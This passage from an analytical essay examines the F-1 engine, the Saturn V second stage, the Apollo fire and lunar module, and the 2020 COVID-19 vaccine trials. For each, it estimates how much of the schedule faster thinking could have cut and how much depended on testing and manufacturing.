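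The propellants entered the chamber through the injector, a metal plate about a meter across with some 6,300 holes. Jets from neighboring holes collided and broke into droplets, which evaporated, mixed and burned. A small rise in pressure on one side of the chamber changes how quickly these steps happen there. If the extra burning comes while the pressure is still high, the disturbance grows into a wave, a problem called combustion instability. In the F-1 the wave usually spun around the chamber about 500 times a second, and with one injector its pressure swings reached four times the normal chamber pressure. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine for NASA, recalled in the agency's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America's First Trips to the Moon* that the instability could burn through the chamber in milliseconds.

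Engineers could calculate the frequencies at which a combustion chamber would resonate, but they could not predict whether a given injector would make it resonate. That depends on how the spray forms, how each droplet evaporates, how turbulence mixes the gases and how fast they react. These processes affect one another and occur on very different scales of time and distance. Von Braun wrote in November 1962 that ten years of research had produced no usable design rules, so the industry had fallen back on "almost a completely empirical approach". A fix for one engine usually did not work on another.

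More time to think would not have filled this gap quickly. Three decades later, in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, Oefelein and Yang (1993) still considered predicting instability a significant challenge and judged full-scale test results to be the most reliable guide for designers.

Rocketdyne had seen the problem early. Between January 1959 and May 1960 it ran 44 full-scale injector tests at a million pounds of thrust, and 20 of them became unstable spontaneously. It then tried to scale up a smaller engine's injector, but that failed too. By late May 1962 an F-1 had run at its rated thrust for the full time required, but on 28 June another one became unstable and burned up completely.

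Two more engines were lost by the following January. Holmes asked whether NASA should start work on a backup, but NASA and Rocketdyne engineers persuaded him that this would divert effort from fixing the F-1.

### Two thousand tests

Rocketdyne responded with Project First, which ran from October 1962 to September 1966 and accounted for about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the F-1's development. Engineers tried 14 injector patterns and 15 layouts of baffles, copper walls that divided the injector's face into compartments and obstructed a spinning wave.

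The engineers also set off small bombs inside running engines. A charge of less than a gram briefly doubled the pressure in the chamber, and they measured how long the engine took to settle. This saved a great deal of testing because they could learn something about an injector's stability from every firing. Without the bombs, they would have needed about 300 trouble-free firings in a row to be 95% sure that an injector became unstable by chance in no more than one firing out of 100. At Project First's pace, that would have taken seven months for a single design.

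Morea credited the baffles with solving the problem, but Oefelein and Yang's test records show that the baffles were necessary but far from sufficient. No injector without baffles recovered reliably from a bomb. The early injectors with baffles did not recover either, and one of them spontaneously became unstable more often than the same pattern without baffles.

The engineers solved the rest of the problem by changing the injector's holes. Experiments at Princeton University had suggested that burning close to the injector sustained the wave, so they widened the fuel holes. This slowed the fuel and made larger droplets, which burned farther down the chamber. In one test series, an injector that had never recovered before the change recovered in 183 milliseconds on average after it. Slowing the fuel further and changing the angle of its jets cut this to 27 milliseconds. Finally, tilting some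 of the oxygen jets away from the baffles reduced typical recovery times in another series from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13.

NASA accepted the flight design in January 1965, 31 months after the explosion. No F-1 became unstable in flight, although Rocketdyne's head of propulsion engineering said in 1967 that nobody fully understood what caused the instability.

### Between one firing and the next

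Project First averaged about 42 tests a month, sixteen times the rate of 1959–60, or one test every seventeen or eighteen hours for four years. Engines were firing for only a small part of that time. In later tests of the finished design, they ran for 88 seconds on average, and 2,000 firings of that length add up to about two days.

At the peak, Rocketdyne had five engine stands at Edwards Air Force Base in California. If the five stands had shared the tests equally, each would have fired every three or four days. Between firings, machinists drilled or built injectors, crews repaired and refueled the stands, and engineers studied the pressure records and chose what to try next.

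Faster thinkers could have analyzed each test's records within an hour, searched older tests for patterns and had several designs ready for the next free stand. They might have found the wider fuel holes after fewer attempts, but workers would still have had to machine the parts. With several stands in use, the engineers could study one result while crews prepared the next test, so much of their thinking did not delay the work. More than 1,300 of the tests were of a single combination of injector pattern and baffles, which the engineers had to refine and then prove reliable.

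No record shows how much of the 31 months went to thinking and how much to testing. If thinking held up the work for between a tenth and a third of that time, thinking ten times faster would have saved about three to nine months.

The engine's oxygen pump left even less evidence, because it kept exploding and the fires destroyed the parts that had failed. Engineers wrongly suspected the seals and bearings at first. McCutcheon writes that in November 1963 a pump failed without catching fire, and when they took it apart they found a broken vane jammed inside. They then strengthened the vanes.

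### Software

The guidance computer was the opposite case. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the machine and wrote its programs. The programs took about 1,400 person-years, nearly all spent on analysis, programming and checking. They outgrew the computer's small memory, and in 1966 NASA had features cut to make them fit. Even the programs had to be manufactured. Workers stored each finished program by threading wires through or around tiny magnetic rings, so the programmers had to stop making changes well before a flight.

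Thinking ten times faster would have removed most of the time this took, but it probably would not have brought any launch forward, at least up to the end of 1966. The computer first flew in August of that year. The programs for the first flight with astronauts were a worry, but the spacecraft was late too. In his account of the delays to the first Saturn V launch, Bilstein blames hardware and does not mention guidance software.

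Other software shortened the checks before launch. The Saturn V had about 5,000 points that engineers had to check repeatedly, and the spacecraft had more than 2,500, while Vanguard, a small rocket of the 1950s, had about 600. Bilstein estimates that without computers, the checks at the launch site might have taken more than a year instead of 12 to 14 weeks. Von Braun's center used two programming languages for testing and each stage's manufacturer used another, so in late 1963 programmers began work on a common one.

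### The second stage

North American's difficulties with the S-II, the Saturn V's second stage, were mostly in manufacturing. The stage was 10 meters wide and almost 25 meters tall, yet its tanks made up only about 3% of its weight when full. To save weight and length, a single insulated wall separated the liquid hydrogen from the liquid oxygen.

The second stage had to become lighter still because the Apollo spacecraft kept getting heavier. To carry one more kilogram to the Moon, engineers could take 14 kilograms out of the first stage, four or five out of the second or one out of the third. The third stage was already in production and lightening the first would have added too little payload, so they thinned the second.

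This made the welding very hard. Each stage had almost a kilometer of welded seams, and in places the edges could be no more than a third of a millimeter out of line. North American had chosen an aluminum alloy that was strong at very low temperatures but awkward to weld. In one of the first attempts to join two sections of tank, the welders had finished 80% of the seam when the heat made the rest bulge out of shape. Insulation also kept coming off the hydrogen tank until the company replaced the glued panels with sprayed-on insulation.

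In October 1964 part of a tank burst in a pressure test. In September 1965 a whole stage broke up during a strength test, though only at 144% of the load it had to withstand. In May 1966 a crew destroyed another stage by pumping too much helium into its hydrogen tank. Nobody had told them that the tank's pressure sensors and relief switches had been disconnected for an earlier test.

By then NASA had lost confidence in North American's management. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, warned in December 1965 that the second stage might push the landing beyond the end of the decade. The company replaced several managers, and NASA sent in its own welding specialists. They recommended keeping the welding tool still and turning the tank on a large table, a method already in use on the first stage. As with the barrier at K-25, the solution combined what people in different organizations already knew.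 North American still did not make a faultless weld at the hardest joint until January 1968.

Faster thinkers could have planned the welding trials and redesigned the insulation sooner, but they would still have had to weld, x-ray, cut out the faults and weld again. The accident of May 1966 happened because people failed to pass on information.

### What set the pace

In the table, the F-1's count starts with the explosion of June 1962 and the S-II's with the burst tank of October 1964. The split for the S-II is a guess based on the repairs and redesigns described above. The periods overlap, so the rows cannot be added together.

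| Item | Months | Thought-bound | Decision | World-bound | On the critical path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the route, May 1961 to July 1962 | 13.5 | 3–8 | 5.5–10.5 | 0 | Yes, for the lunar module |
| F-1 instability, June 1962 to January 1965 | 31 | 3–10 | 0 | 21–28 | Feared at the time, but it had slack |
| S-II manufacturing, October 1964 to January 1967 | 27 | 1–5 | 0 | 22–26 | Yes, for the first Saturn V, by early 1966 |

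The F-1 did not decide the date of the landing, though in early 1963 Holmes had good reason to think it would, since NASA had no other engine for the job. In April 1965, two months ahead of schedule, five F-1s fired together on a test version of the first stage. NASA fully approved the engine for flights with astronauts in September 1966, about four months before the first S-II second stage meant for flight reached Florida in late January 1967. Solving the F-1's instability several months sooner would only have meant a longer wait for the S-II.

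The first Saturn V could not fly without a working S-II, because NASA had decided to launch it with every stage live. In May 1967, after inspectors found hairline cracks in other S-II tanks, NASA took the assembled rocket apart to examine its welds. The launch slipped from August to 9 November. Thinking ten times faster might have made the S-II ready one to four and a half months earlier, but the launch would have moved up by less because, as Bilstein notes, other parts of the rocket and the ground equipment also needed changes.

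The same speed-up would have let work on the lunar module begin about three to seven months earlier. That could have helped the landing more, since the module was late for its first flights.

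## Apollo, 1967–1969: the fire, the lunar module and the flight tests

NASA planned to launch a crew into Earth orbit on 21 February 1967 in the command module, the cabin in which Apollo's astronauts would travel to the Moon and back. The schedule allowed for a Moon landing before the end of 1968. On 27 January, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee rehearsed the countdown in the cabin on the launch pad. Technicians sealed the hatches and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than sea-level pressure. At 6:31 that evening a fire broke out inside. Rescuers needed five and a half minutes to remove the hatches, and found all three astronauts dead.

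No American flew in space between November 1966 and October 1968, a gap of 23 months. Twenty of those months came after the fire.

### From the fire to a crewed flight

About 1,500 people worked on the investigation. *Chariots for Apollo* describes how they took the burned spacecraft apart next to a nearly identical one. They never identified the spark, but the review board could recommend changes without knowing the source. By 25 February it was already recommending fewer flammable materials, a hatch that opened quickly and emergency procedures for a cabin fire on the pad. It issued its full report of almost 3,000 pages on 5 April.

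In mid-April NASA sent Frank Borman, an astronaut who had served on the board, to North American's factory with a team that could approve changes on the spot. Engineers had begun planning some of the changes, including a single hatch, before the fire. In June George Low, the new manager of the spacecraft program, reported that his staff had identified the necessary changes and were making them. He expected a complete recovery to take more than 14 months even if everything went perfectly.

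Spacecraft 101, which would carry the first crew, had been ready for testing in July 1966. According to *Tastes of Triumph*, a later chapter of the same history, it returned to testing in December 1967, after workers had changed its wiring, hatch and tunnel. North American shipped it to Florida at the end of May 1968, and it flew as Apollo 7 on 11 October.

The stages overlapped, so the dates dividing them in this table are approximate. The ranges are rough estimates, made the same way as in the earlier tables.

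| Stage | Months | Thought-bound | Decision | World-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause, January to April 1967 | 2 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–2 |
| Redesigning, April to June 1967 | 2.5 | 1–2.5 | 0 | 0–1.5 |
| Rebuilding, June to December 1967 | 6 | 0–1 | 0 | 5–6 |
| Testing and preparing for launch, December 1967 to October 1968 | 10 | 0–1.5 | 0 | 8.5–10 |
| Total | 20.5 | 1–6 | 0–1 | 14.5–19.5 |

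Thinking ten times faster would have saved 1 to 5.5 months. Even the redesign required experiments. Engineers ran more than 3,000 laboratory tests on more than 500 materials.

A change to the cabin air probably saved more. Many people wanted a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen throughout the flight, but NASA would have had to rebuild the command module completely, because it could hold only about half of sea-level pressure in space. Max Faget, who led engineering at the Houston center, suggested using 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen on the pad and replacing it with pure oxygen after launch. According to *Race with the Decade*, another chapter of the history, this required no structural changes. NASA adopted the plan in March 1968, after three series of fire tests.

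In 1965 engineers studied the risk of fire in pure oxygen, but they mostly considered fires in space. Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned the spacecraft program's manager about fires on the ground in September 1966. Borman's testimony after the fire that nobody had seriously considered the danger of high-pressure oxygen and flammable materials on the ground was therefore not quite true. NASA had four months to act on Paige's warning, so the problem was less a lack of time to think than a failure to take the risk seriously.

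The fire delayed crewed flights by 20 months but probably delayed the landing by far less, because neither the Saturn V rocket nor the lunar module was ready in early 1967, and engineers used the pause to catch up. Fire-related changes added three to four months to the lunar module's deliveries, and that figure is a better guide to the effect on the landing than the 20-month gap.

### Flying every stage at once

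NASA had already made its largest cut to the flight schedule. In the autumn of 1963, George Mueller, who had just replaced Holmes as head of human spaceflight, told the agency's centers that he wanted "all-up" flights as early as possible (*Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, 1963). In all-up testing, a rocket's first flight has all its stages live, instead of stages being added one flight at a time.

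Von Braun's team had always worked one stage at a time. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun recalled that Mueller's plan sounded reckless but its reasoning was impeccable. If engineers replaced the upper stages with tanks of water, the rocket would be much shorter than the real one and would bend and fly differently. If they filled full-sized tanks with liquid hydrogen to get the shape and weight right, they might as well burn it.

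According to von Braun, before Mueller arrived NASA would have wanted at least ten uncrewed flights of the Saturn V, with the Moon landing on perhaps the seventeenth flight. NASA instead flew it twice without a crew and landed on the sixth flight, 11 flights earlier. Mueller's memo does not fully explain the reduction, because his official schedule still had six uncrewed flights before the first crewed one, though he wanted planners to allow for a crew after two successes. NASA could drop the other four uncrewed flights only because the early flights went well enough.

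Mueller's schedule had most Saturn V launches two months apart. At that rate, 11 more flights would have taken 22 months and pushed the landing to about May 1971. That delay is probably an upper limit, because NASA would have shortened the old plan as the deadline approached. An introduction to a reprint of the memo puts the time saved at several months or more. By either estimate, Mueller shortened flight testing by choosing a better plan.

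Apollo 4, the first all-up flight of a Saturn V, took off on 9 November 1967, four years after the memo and ten months later than Mueller had planned. The flight lasted about nine hours, and almost everything worked. It tested all three stages, restarted the third in orbit and sent a command module into the atmosphere at 40,000 km/h to check its heat shield.

### What Apollo 6 revealed

The second Saturn V flight, Apollo 6 on 4 April 1968, went much worse than the first. About two minutes after launch, the first stage's thrust began to fluctuate, and the rocket vibrated lengthwise for 30 seconds, a problem engineers call pogo. A panel blew off the section that would house the lunar module. Two of the second stage's five engines shut down early. The third stage failed to restart in orbit, which on a lunar mission would have prevented the crew from leaving for the Moon.

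Pogo had shaken Apollo 4 too, but only at 0.1 g. On Apollo 6 it reached 0.6 g in the command module, while the limit for crewed flights in the earlier Gemini program had been 0.25 g. Apollo 6 carried a dummy lunar module with the shape and weight of a real one, instead of the dead weight used on Apollo 4, and this changed how the rocket vibrated. Engineers had also accidentally tuned two of the first-stage engines to the same frequency.

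As many as 1,000 engineers worked on pogo. They tried injecting helium into the liquid-oxygen lines to break up the vibration, but this made it worse in four of Rocketdyne's first six engine tests. They finally trapped helium in valves just above the engines, where it absorbed pressure surges.

The engine failures came from the propellant lines that fed the igniters. Each line had a flexible section, or bellows. In ground tests, liquid air on the outside damped the bellows' vibrations, but in a vacuum the bellows shook violently and broke. Engineers replaced the lines with stronger ones without bellows. To prevent the panels from bursting again, they drilled vent holes and added a layer of cork to keep the structure cool.

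Engineers could have tested the igniter line in a vacuum before Apollo 6, and the smaller bounce on Apollo 4 gave some warning of the pogo. But the pogo's full strength depended on how the rocket, its engines and its cargo vibrated together, which engineers first saw in flight. On 19 September, five and a half months after Apollo 6, Mueller's certification board cleared the Saturn V to carry a crew. Most of that time went to building test equipment, firing engines and shaking structures.

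### The lunar module falls behind

By then the lunar module was the main worry. Grumman had started late because of the long argument over the route to the Moon. The first flight model, LM-1, reached Florida in June 1967, seven months late, and flew without a crew as Apollo 5 in January 1968. The guidance program allowed four seconds for the craft to reach the required speed, but with a partly pressurized tank the descent engine needed six, so the guidance system shut it down. Controllers took over from the ground and completed the main tests. In March NASA canceled a second uncrewed flight.

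The worst remaining problem was combustion instability in the ascent engine, the only engine that could lift astronauts off the Moon. Its builder, Bell, had been struggling with the injector, so NASA paid Rocketdyne to develop another. By May 1968 Rocketdyne's version was more stable but had other shortcomings. Low decided to combine Rocketdyne's injector with Bell's engine. By mid-June the engine had passed 53 tests, and Low expected it to qualify by mid-August.

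Inspectors had also found cracks in aluminum parts under stress. They should have caught the problem in a 1964 survey, but they had done it badly. By February 1968 Grumman had examined more than 1,400 different components in six landers. It found no major cracks in the parts it could reach, and used a heavier alloy in parts it had not yet assembled. One window fractured in a heat test and another blew out of a lander. Technicians broke wires while they reworked equipment in the cramped cabin. The craft was too heavy again, so in the spring Grumman set out to remove another 90 kg.

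LM-3, the first lander meant for a crew, arrived in Florida in June 1968 with more than 100 defects. After a month of inspection, NASA's quality chief listed 19 areas that still needed the certification board's attention. Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program's director, recalled in *The Shakedown Cruises* that electrical interference was also disrupting the tests. NASA had planned to fly LM-3 in December, but the best estimates now put the flight no earlier than February 1969, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, and Phillips expected March.

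Faster thinkers could have traced the interference sooner, and might have suggested the combined ascent engine before the two companies spent months working separately. They could have helped less with the broken wires and careless inspection, because those required better workmanship.

### Ten days in August

NASA had planned five crewed steps, ending with the landing. The first would test the command module alone, near the Earth. The next three would add the lunar module and fly both craft in low Earth orbit, then in high Earth orbit, and then around the Moon. Every step after the first needed a lunar module. NASA had a good command module and a Saturn V, but without LM-3 it had nothing useful to fly under this plan between Apollo 7 and the following spring.

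Low realized in July that the command module could go to the Moon by itself. The flight would test navigation, communications and temperature control at that distance, none of which required a lander. Low's center had already argued in September 1967 for a flight around the Moon before the landing, but Mueller had objected that "Apollo should not go to the moon to develop procedures."

Low kept quiet while the pogo problem was unresolved. On 7 August he asked Christopher Kraft, the head of flight operations, whether such a mission was possible that year. By the morning of 9 August Kraft had concluded that the ground controllers and the spacecraft's computer could handle it. Low won over the director of the Houston center that morning, and by 2:30 p.m. they were in Huntsville with von Braun, Phillips and the head of the launch center. The launch center's managers had told Low the day before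 that they could launch in January, but now thought they could be ready by 1 December. The group kept the plan secret under the name "Sam's Budget Exercise".

Over the next few days engineers compared the available spacecraft with the one NASA had meant to send to the Moon, and chose a dummy to stand in for the lander. Kraft found that they would have to wait until 20 December to launch in daylight, which would make a rescue at sea easier. On 14 August the planners met NASA's deputy head, Thomas Paine, in Washington. Paine reminded them that they had recently doubted whether it was safe to put a crew on the third Saturn V. Von Braun answered that once they had decided to put a crew on it, it did not matter how far the crew went.

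NASA's head, James Webb, was in Vienna with Mueller. Webb was shocked and at first wanted to refuse. On 16 August he allowed preparations to go ahead but would not let anyone announce a trip to the Moon. By 17 August, ten days after Low's question to Kraft, Phillips had told Houston to prepare for a December launch.

The final decision had to wait for Apollo 7, which flew for almost 11 days in October 1968. The engine that would have to bring a crew home from lunar orbit fired eight times without trouble. Paine, by then acting head of NASA, approved the lunar mission on 11 November. Apollo 8 left on 21 December and circled the Moon ten times.

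The lander still did not fly until March 1969, on Apollo 9. But NASA no longer needed the flight to high Earth orbit, because Apollo 8 had gone much farther. Apollo 10 took a lander around the Moon in May, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July. If NASA had kept the high-orbit flight and the same two-month intervals, the landing would have slipped to about September. Donald Slayton, who chose the crews, said in August 1968 that the new plan was the only chance of reaching the Moon before the end of 1969. At two-month intervals, the old plan could also have met that deadline, but it would have left little time to recover from a failure.

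NASA therefore gained about two months and somewhat reduced its risk of missing the deadline. The thinking took only days, so doing it ten times faster would have saved almost no time. The gain depended on someone having the idea while a rocket and a command module were available to carry it out.

### Could NASA have dropped more flights?

Apollo 10 was the best remaining candidate. In May 1967 officials in Washington had thought that the fourth crewed flight might land, which would have put the landing in May 1969 instead of July. Officials in Houston considered this unrealistic. Apollo 8 had since answered many of their questions about deep space, but it carried no lander and so could not test a rendezvous around the Moon. If Apollo 10 had landed, its crew would have depended on a maneuver nobody had practiced in lunar orbit. Apollo 11's lander would also have had to be ready two months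 sooner.

Skipping Apollo 6 would have been a much worse choice, because its faults would have appeared with astronauts on board. Planners also considered launching the command module and lander on two smaller rockets, but this would not have helped because the mission would still have needed LM-3. Once the lander was delayed until March 1969, rearranging the flights could probably have saved no more than another two months.

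### The Apollo tally

The count runs from Kennedy's speech on 25 May 1961 to the landing on 20 July 1969. It follows the lunar module, the last major part to be ready. The wide range for its design reflects an assumption that thinking took between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and that models, test parts and engine firings took the rest.

| Stretch | Months | Thought-bound | Decision | World-bound |
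|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the route, May 1961 to July 1962 | 13.5 | 3–8 | 5.5–10.5 | 0 |
| Choosing a builder, July to November 1962 | 4 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 0 |
| Designing the lunar module, November 1962 to the end of 1965 | 38 | 9–28 | 0 | 10–29 |
| Building landers and fixing faults, January 1966 to June 1968 | 29.5 | 2–8 | 0 | 21.5–27.5 |
| Preparing LM-3 for flight, June 1968 to March 1969 | 8.5 | 0–2 | 0 | 6.5–8.5 |
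| Apollo 9 to the landing, March to July 1969 | 4.5 | 0–1 | 0 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Total | 98 | 15–49 | 7.5–13.5 | 41.5–69.5 |

On this path alone, thinking ten times faster would have saved about 13 to 44 months. But a finished lander would have had to wait for a Saturn V that could carry a crew, and that rocket was ready less than three months before the lander.

Suppose thinking took up 6 to 18 months of the schedule for the rocket's second stage before its tank burst in October 1964, 1 to 5 months of the manufacturing troubles that followed, and up to 2 months of the repairs after Apollo 6. Thinking ten times faster would then have made the rocket ready about 6 to 22 months sooner. The rocket was already ready before the lander, and with that lead added, the landing could have come about 9 to 25 months earlier, a cut of 9% to 26%. This assumes that faster thinking would also have brought the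 command module forward by at least as much.

It also assumes that Congress would have funded the work sooner. At its peak, Apollo took 32% of the federal research and development budget (Seamans, *Project Apollo*, 2005). Webb often told congressional committees that even a small cut would end the country's chance of landing within the decade. If engineers had finished the designs a year earlier, NASA would have needed the money for factories, test stands and rockets a year earlier too.

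The deadline also influenced how much risk NASA's managers would accept. They sent the second Apollo crew to the Moon partly because they were running out of time, and the first landing came five months before the deadline. With another year, they might well have used part of it for the test flights they had dropped.

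## The COVID-19 vaccines, 2020: two days of design and eleven months of testing

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of a new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, scientists at Moderna, a biotechnology company in Massachusetts, and at the US government's Vaccine Research Center had fixed the design of a vaccine against it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized that vaccine for emergency use on 18 December. Design took two of the 342 days between the sharing of the sequence and the authorization, or 0.6%.

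The COVID-19 vaccines fit the popular account better than any other crash program. In January, though, Moderna had only a design that might work, and it did not find out until November that it did. The Week's *Coronavirus* said that Moderna had had an effective vaccine since January, and repeated another magazine's line that the design "took all of one weekend". The 0.6% also does not count the thinking done in the other 340 days, when people chose doses, planned trials and analyzed results.

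### Moderna's dates and Pfizer's

The early dates in this table come from a statement by Moderna (2020). Most of the later ones come from *Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge* (2021), in which Moderna's president described the work to a House subcommittee.

| Event | Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists fix the design | 13 January | 2 |
| Moderna completes the first batch for use in people | 7 February | 27 |
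| Moderna ships the batch | 24 February | 44 |
| First volunteer receives an injection | 16 March | 65 |
| Phase 2 trial begins | 29 May | 139 |
| Phase 3 trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
| Moderna applies for authorization | 30 November | 324 |
| FDA authorizes the vaccine | 18 December | 342 |

Pfizer, working with the German company BioNTech, also began its phase 3 trial on 27 July and published results on 18 November. Britain authorized the vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. The FDA authorized it on 11 December, after 335 days.

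Some accounts mix Moderna's dates with Pfizer's. An article in Asterisk by the statistician Witold Więcek counts the 65 days before Moderna's first injection and another 270 from then to authorization. But those 270 days end on 11 December, when the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine. The FDA authorized Moderna's a week later, 277 days after Moderna's first injection.

Operation Warp Speed played no part in the design. The government announced the program on 15 May, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), about four months after Moderna's design was ready. Another federal program had committed up to $483 million to Moderna in April.

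### What the two days rested on

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries instructions that a cell follows to make a protein. Moderna's vaccine delivers the instructions for the coronavirus's spike protein, which the virus uses to attach to and enter cells. The recipient's cells make the spike, and the immune system learns to attack it. To design the vaccine, scientists had to choose a protein and write an mRNA sequence that encodes it.

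The vaccine's designers already knew to choose the spike protein from Moderna's work since 2015 on vaccines for two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. They also knew how to alter it. As *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19* explains, they used the full spike and changed two of its amino acids to proline, which holds the protein in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell.

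The mRNA also needed a package to protect it and carry it into cells. Moderna had spent years developing one made of tiny fat particles. The company had made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the two years before the pandemic and raised over $5 billion in a decade. Wellcome Trust's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022), which drew on interviews with 88 experts, credits decades of research on vaccine technologies, coronaviruses and protein structure.

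Moderna and the government scientists had agreed to start a dry run as soon as someone posted the sequence. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* recounts that Barney Graham, of the Vaccine Research Center, wanted to know how quickly they could respond to a new virus. In 1939, by contrast, American physicists waited months for the government to send them $6,000.

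Inovio, a company developing DNA vaccines, took even less than two days. It designed its candidate three hours after it received the sequence, according to Make Medicines Affordable's *23 January 2020* (2020). But by the end of January 2021, the FDA had authorized only the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

A count starting in 2015 would cover about six years, and nobody has worked out how much of that time was spent thinking. Much of the earlier work was making particles and testing them in animals and people. The two days were only the time it took to adapt a nearly finished design. Designing a vaccine against a virus from a family that nobody had studied might have taken years.

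### How the trial phases overlapped

Vaccine developers normally run human trials in three phases. In phase 1, they give the vaccine to fewer than 100 healthy volunteers to look for side effects at different doses. In phase 2, they give it to dozens or hundreds more to study the immune response and choose the dose. In phase 3, they give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo (an injection with no vaccine in it) and count how many in each group fall ill.

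Moderna's phase 1 trial enrolled 45 adults, who each received two injections of 25, 100 or 250 micrograms, 28 days apart. Researchers planned to follow them for a year after the second injection. If Moderna had waited for that trial to finish, phase 2 could not have begun before April 2021.

Moderna announced early phase 1 results on 18 May 2020. Eight volunteers had produced antibodies that could neutralize the virus. Phase 2 started eleven days later and finished enrolling its 600 volunteers on 8 July. Phase 3 began on 27 July, before the last of those 600 would have been due for a second injection.

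The Manhattan Project had used the same concurrency at Oak Ridge, with similar risks. Więcek thinks it reasonable to assume that more than half of vaccines fail at each phase, so a company that prepares the next phase early will often waste its money. Government funding made this risk easier to accept. Some companies also ran animal studies during the human trials instead of before them. But GAO found that every company in the program collected safety and antibody data from a small group before starting a large trial.

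The overlap still left some planning to do. *Moderna shares positive early results of NIAID-led COVID-19 vaccine study* (Federal Laboratory Consortium, 2020) reported that in May, Moderna expected its phase 3 dose to be between 25 and 100 micrograms and could start the trial in July only if it finished the trial plan. Phase 3 started ten weeks after the first phase 1 results. People who thought faster could have finished the plan sooner, though Moderna also had to make doses and arrange clinics for 30,000 volunteers.

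### Waiting for people to fall ill

The phase 3 trials were event-driven, meaning that they reported once a set number of participants had fallen ill. If n people are at risk and a share r of them falls ill each week, the expected number of cases after t weeks is n × r × t. To reach C cases, the trial must wait

t = C / (n × r).

Doubling the number of participants or the infection rate halves the wait. If the vaccine works well, almost all the cases occur in the placebo group, so n is roughly the size of that group.

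Więcek estimates that each COVID-19 trial needed about 100 to 200 cases to show convincingly that a vaccine was highly effective. If 1.5 in every 1,000 people given a placebo fell ill each week, a placebo group of 15,000, about the size of Moderna's, would produce 22 or 23 cases a week and reach 150 in just under seven weeks. A group of 30,000 would get there in a little over three weeks.

By 21 November, Moderna's trial had recorded 196 COVID-19 cases, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, according to Healio's *FDA committee recommends authorizing second COVID-19 vaccine in US* (2020). The groups were about equal in size, so the vaccine had prevented about 94% (1 − 11/185) of the cases that would otherwise have occurred in the vaccine group.

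Adding participants shortens only part of a trial. Everyone still has to wait for the second injection and then for immunity to develop. If clinics enroll 250 people a day, they also need 120 days to fill a trial of 30,000. A trial of 60,000 would have the same number of participants on each of those days, so cases would accumulate no faster during that time. To save time, the company has to recruit faster, which takes more clinics and nurses.

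Faster thinkers could help somewhat by predicting where infections were about to rise and recruiting volunteers there, but they could not change the infection rate itself. The trials collected cases much faster once that rate rose sharply in the autumn of 2020.

### Two months of safety data

In October 2020, more than two months after phase 3 had begun, the FDA told companies how much safety data it expected. Its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) called for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last injection, which meant observing at least half of the participants for that long.

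Więcek, in *Clinical trials for accelerating pandemic vaccines*, argues that this rule, rather than the time needed to show that the vaccines worked, determined when the FDA could authorize them. Moderna's dates support the argument, though the gap was small. The cutoff for its first efficacy data was 7 November, according to RAPS's *VRBPAC another thumbs up this time for Moderna's* (2020). The FDA's briefing summary on the vaccine gives a median follow-up of seven weeks on 11 November and nine weeks on 25 November, so the median must have passed two months around 23 November, 16 days after the first efficacy cutoff.

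Without the rule, efficacy data might have been ready even earlier. Pfizer originally planned to check its results after only 32 cases, and Więcek writes that companies dropped or delayed some early checks after talking to regulators. Nobody knows how many weeks those checks would have saved.

Two FDA officials defended the rule in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020), explaining that harmful reactions to vaccines generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and assess them. A shorter period might also fail to show that a vaccine's protection faded quickly. For full approval the FDA usually wanted at least six months of safety data, and the World Health Organization was proposing three months for emergency use.

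These are good reasons to wait two months, but they do not explain why half the participants had to reach that point. Więcek asks why the FDA did not choose a quarter, or everyone. Suppose the FDA had applied the two-month rule to the first 3,000 people vaccinated. A trial that recruits 250 people a day and vaccinates half of them reaches that number in 24 days, but takes 60 days to recruit half of its 30,000 participants. The safety data would have been ready 36 days sooner, and the date would then have depended on the efficacy data.

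A smaller group would have made rare harms easier to miss. A side effect that affects one person in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 people. Among 7,500 people, about half of Moderna's vaccine group, the same is true of a side effect that affects one in 2,500. The FDA was also trying to protect public confidence. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes how the agency published the guidance amid reports that the White House had blocked it.

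Więcek's better suggestion is to collect the safety data earlier, in a separate trial. Więcek, Johnston and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Vaccines at Velocity* that a large safety trial could have met the two-month requirement by late August 2020, though they admit that this schedule is very ambitious. In May, when such a trial would have had to start, Moderna had published antibody results from only eight people and was still choosing its dose.

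### Writing up the results and reviewing them

The waiting ended in late November. Moderna applied for authorization nine days after its main efficacy cutoff, and its staff spent most of that time cleaning and analyzing the data and writing the application. Więcek notes that cleaning trial data can normally take months. Much of this work was done during the trial, so it did not delay the result.

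The FDA then took 18 days to authorize the vaccine. Its staff analyzed Moderna's data themselves, and an outside advisory committee met on 17 December, the day before authorization. Pink Sheet's *Pandemic Logistics* reported that staff had not by then verified all the additional data Moderna sent on 4 and 7 December.

The FDA had shortened its review by asking companies to send manufacturing details at least a month before they applied. Faster reading could have shortened it further, but Moderna didn't control the committee's meeting or the decision, so all 18 days count as decision time here. Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine nine days before the FDA did.

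### The case for infecting volunteers

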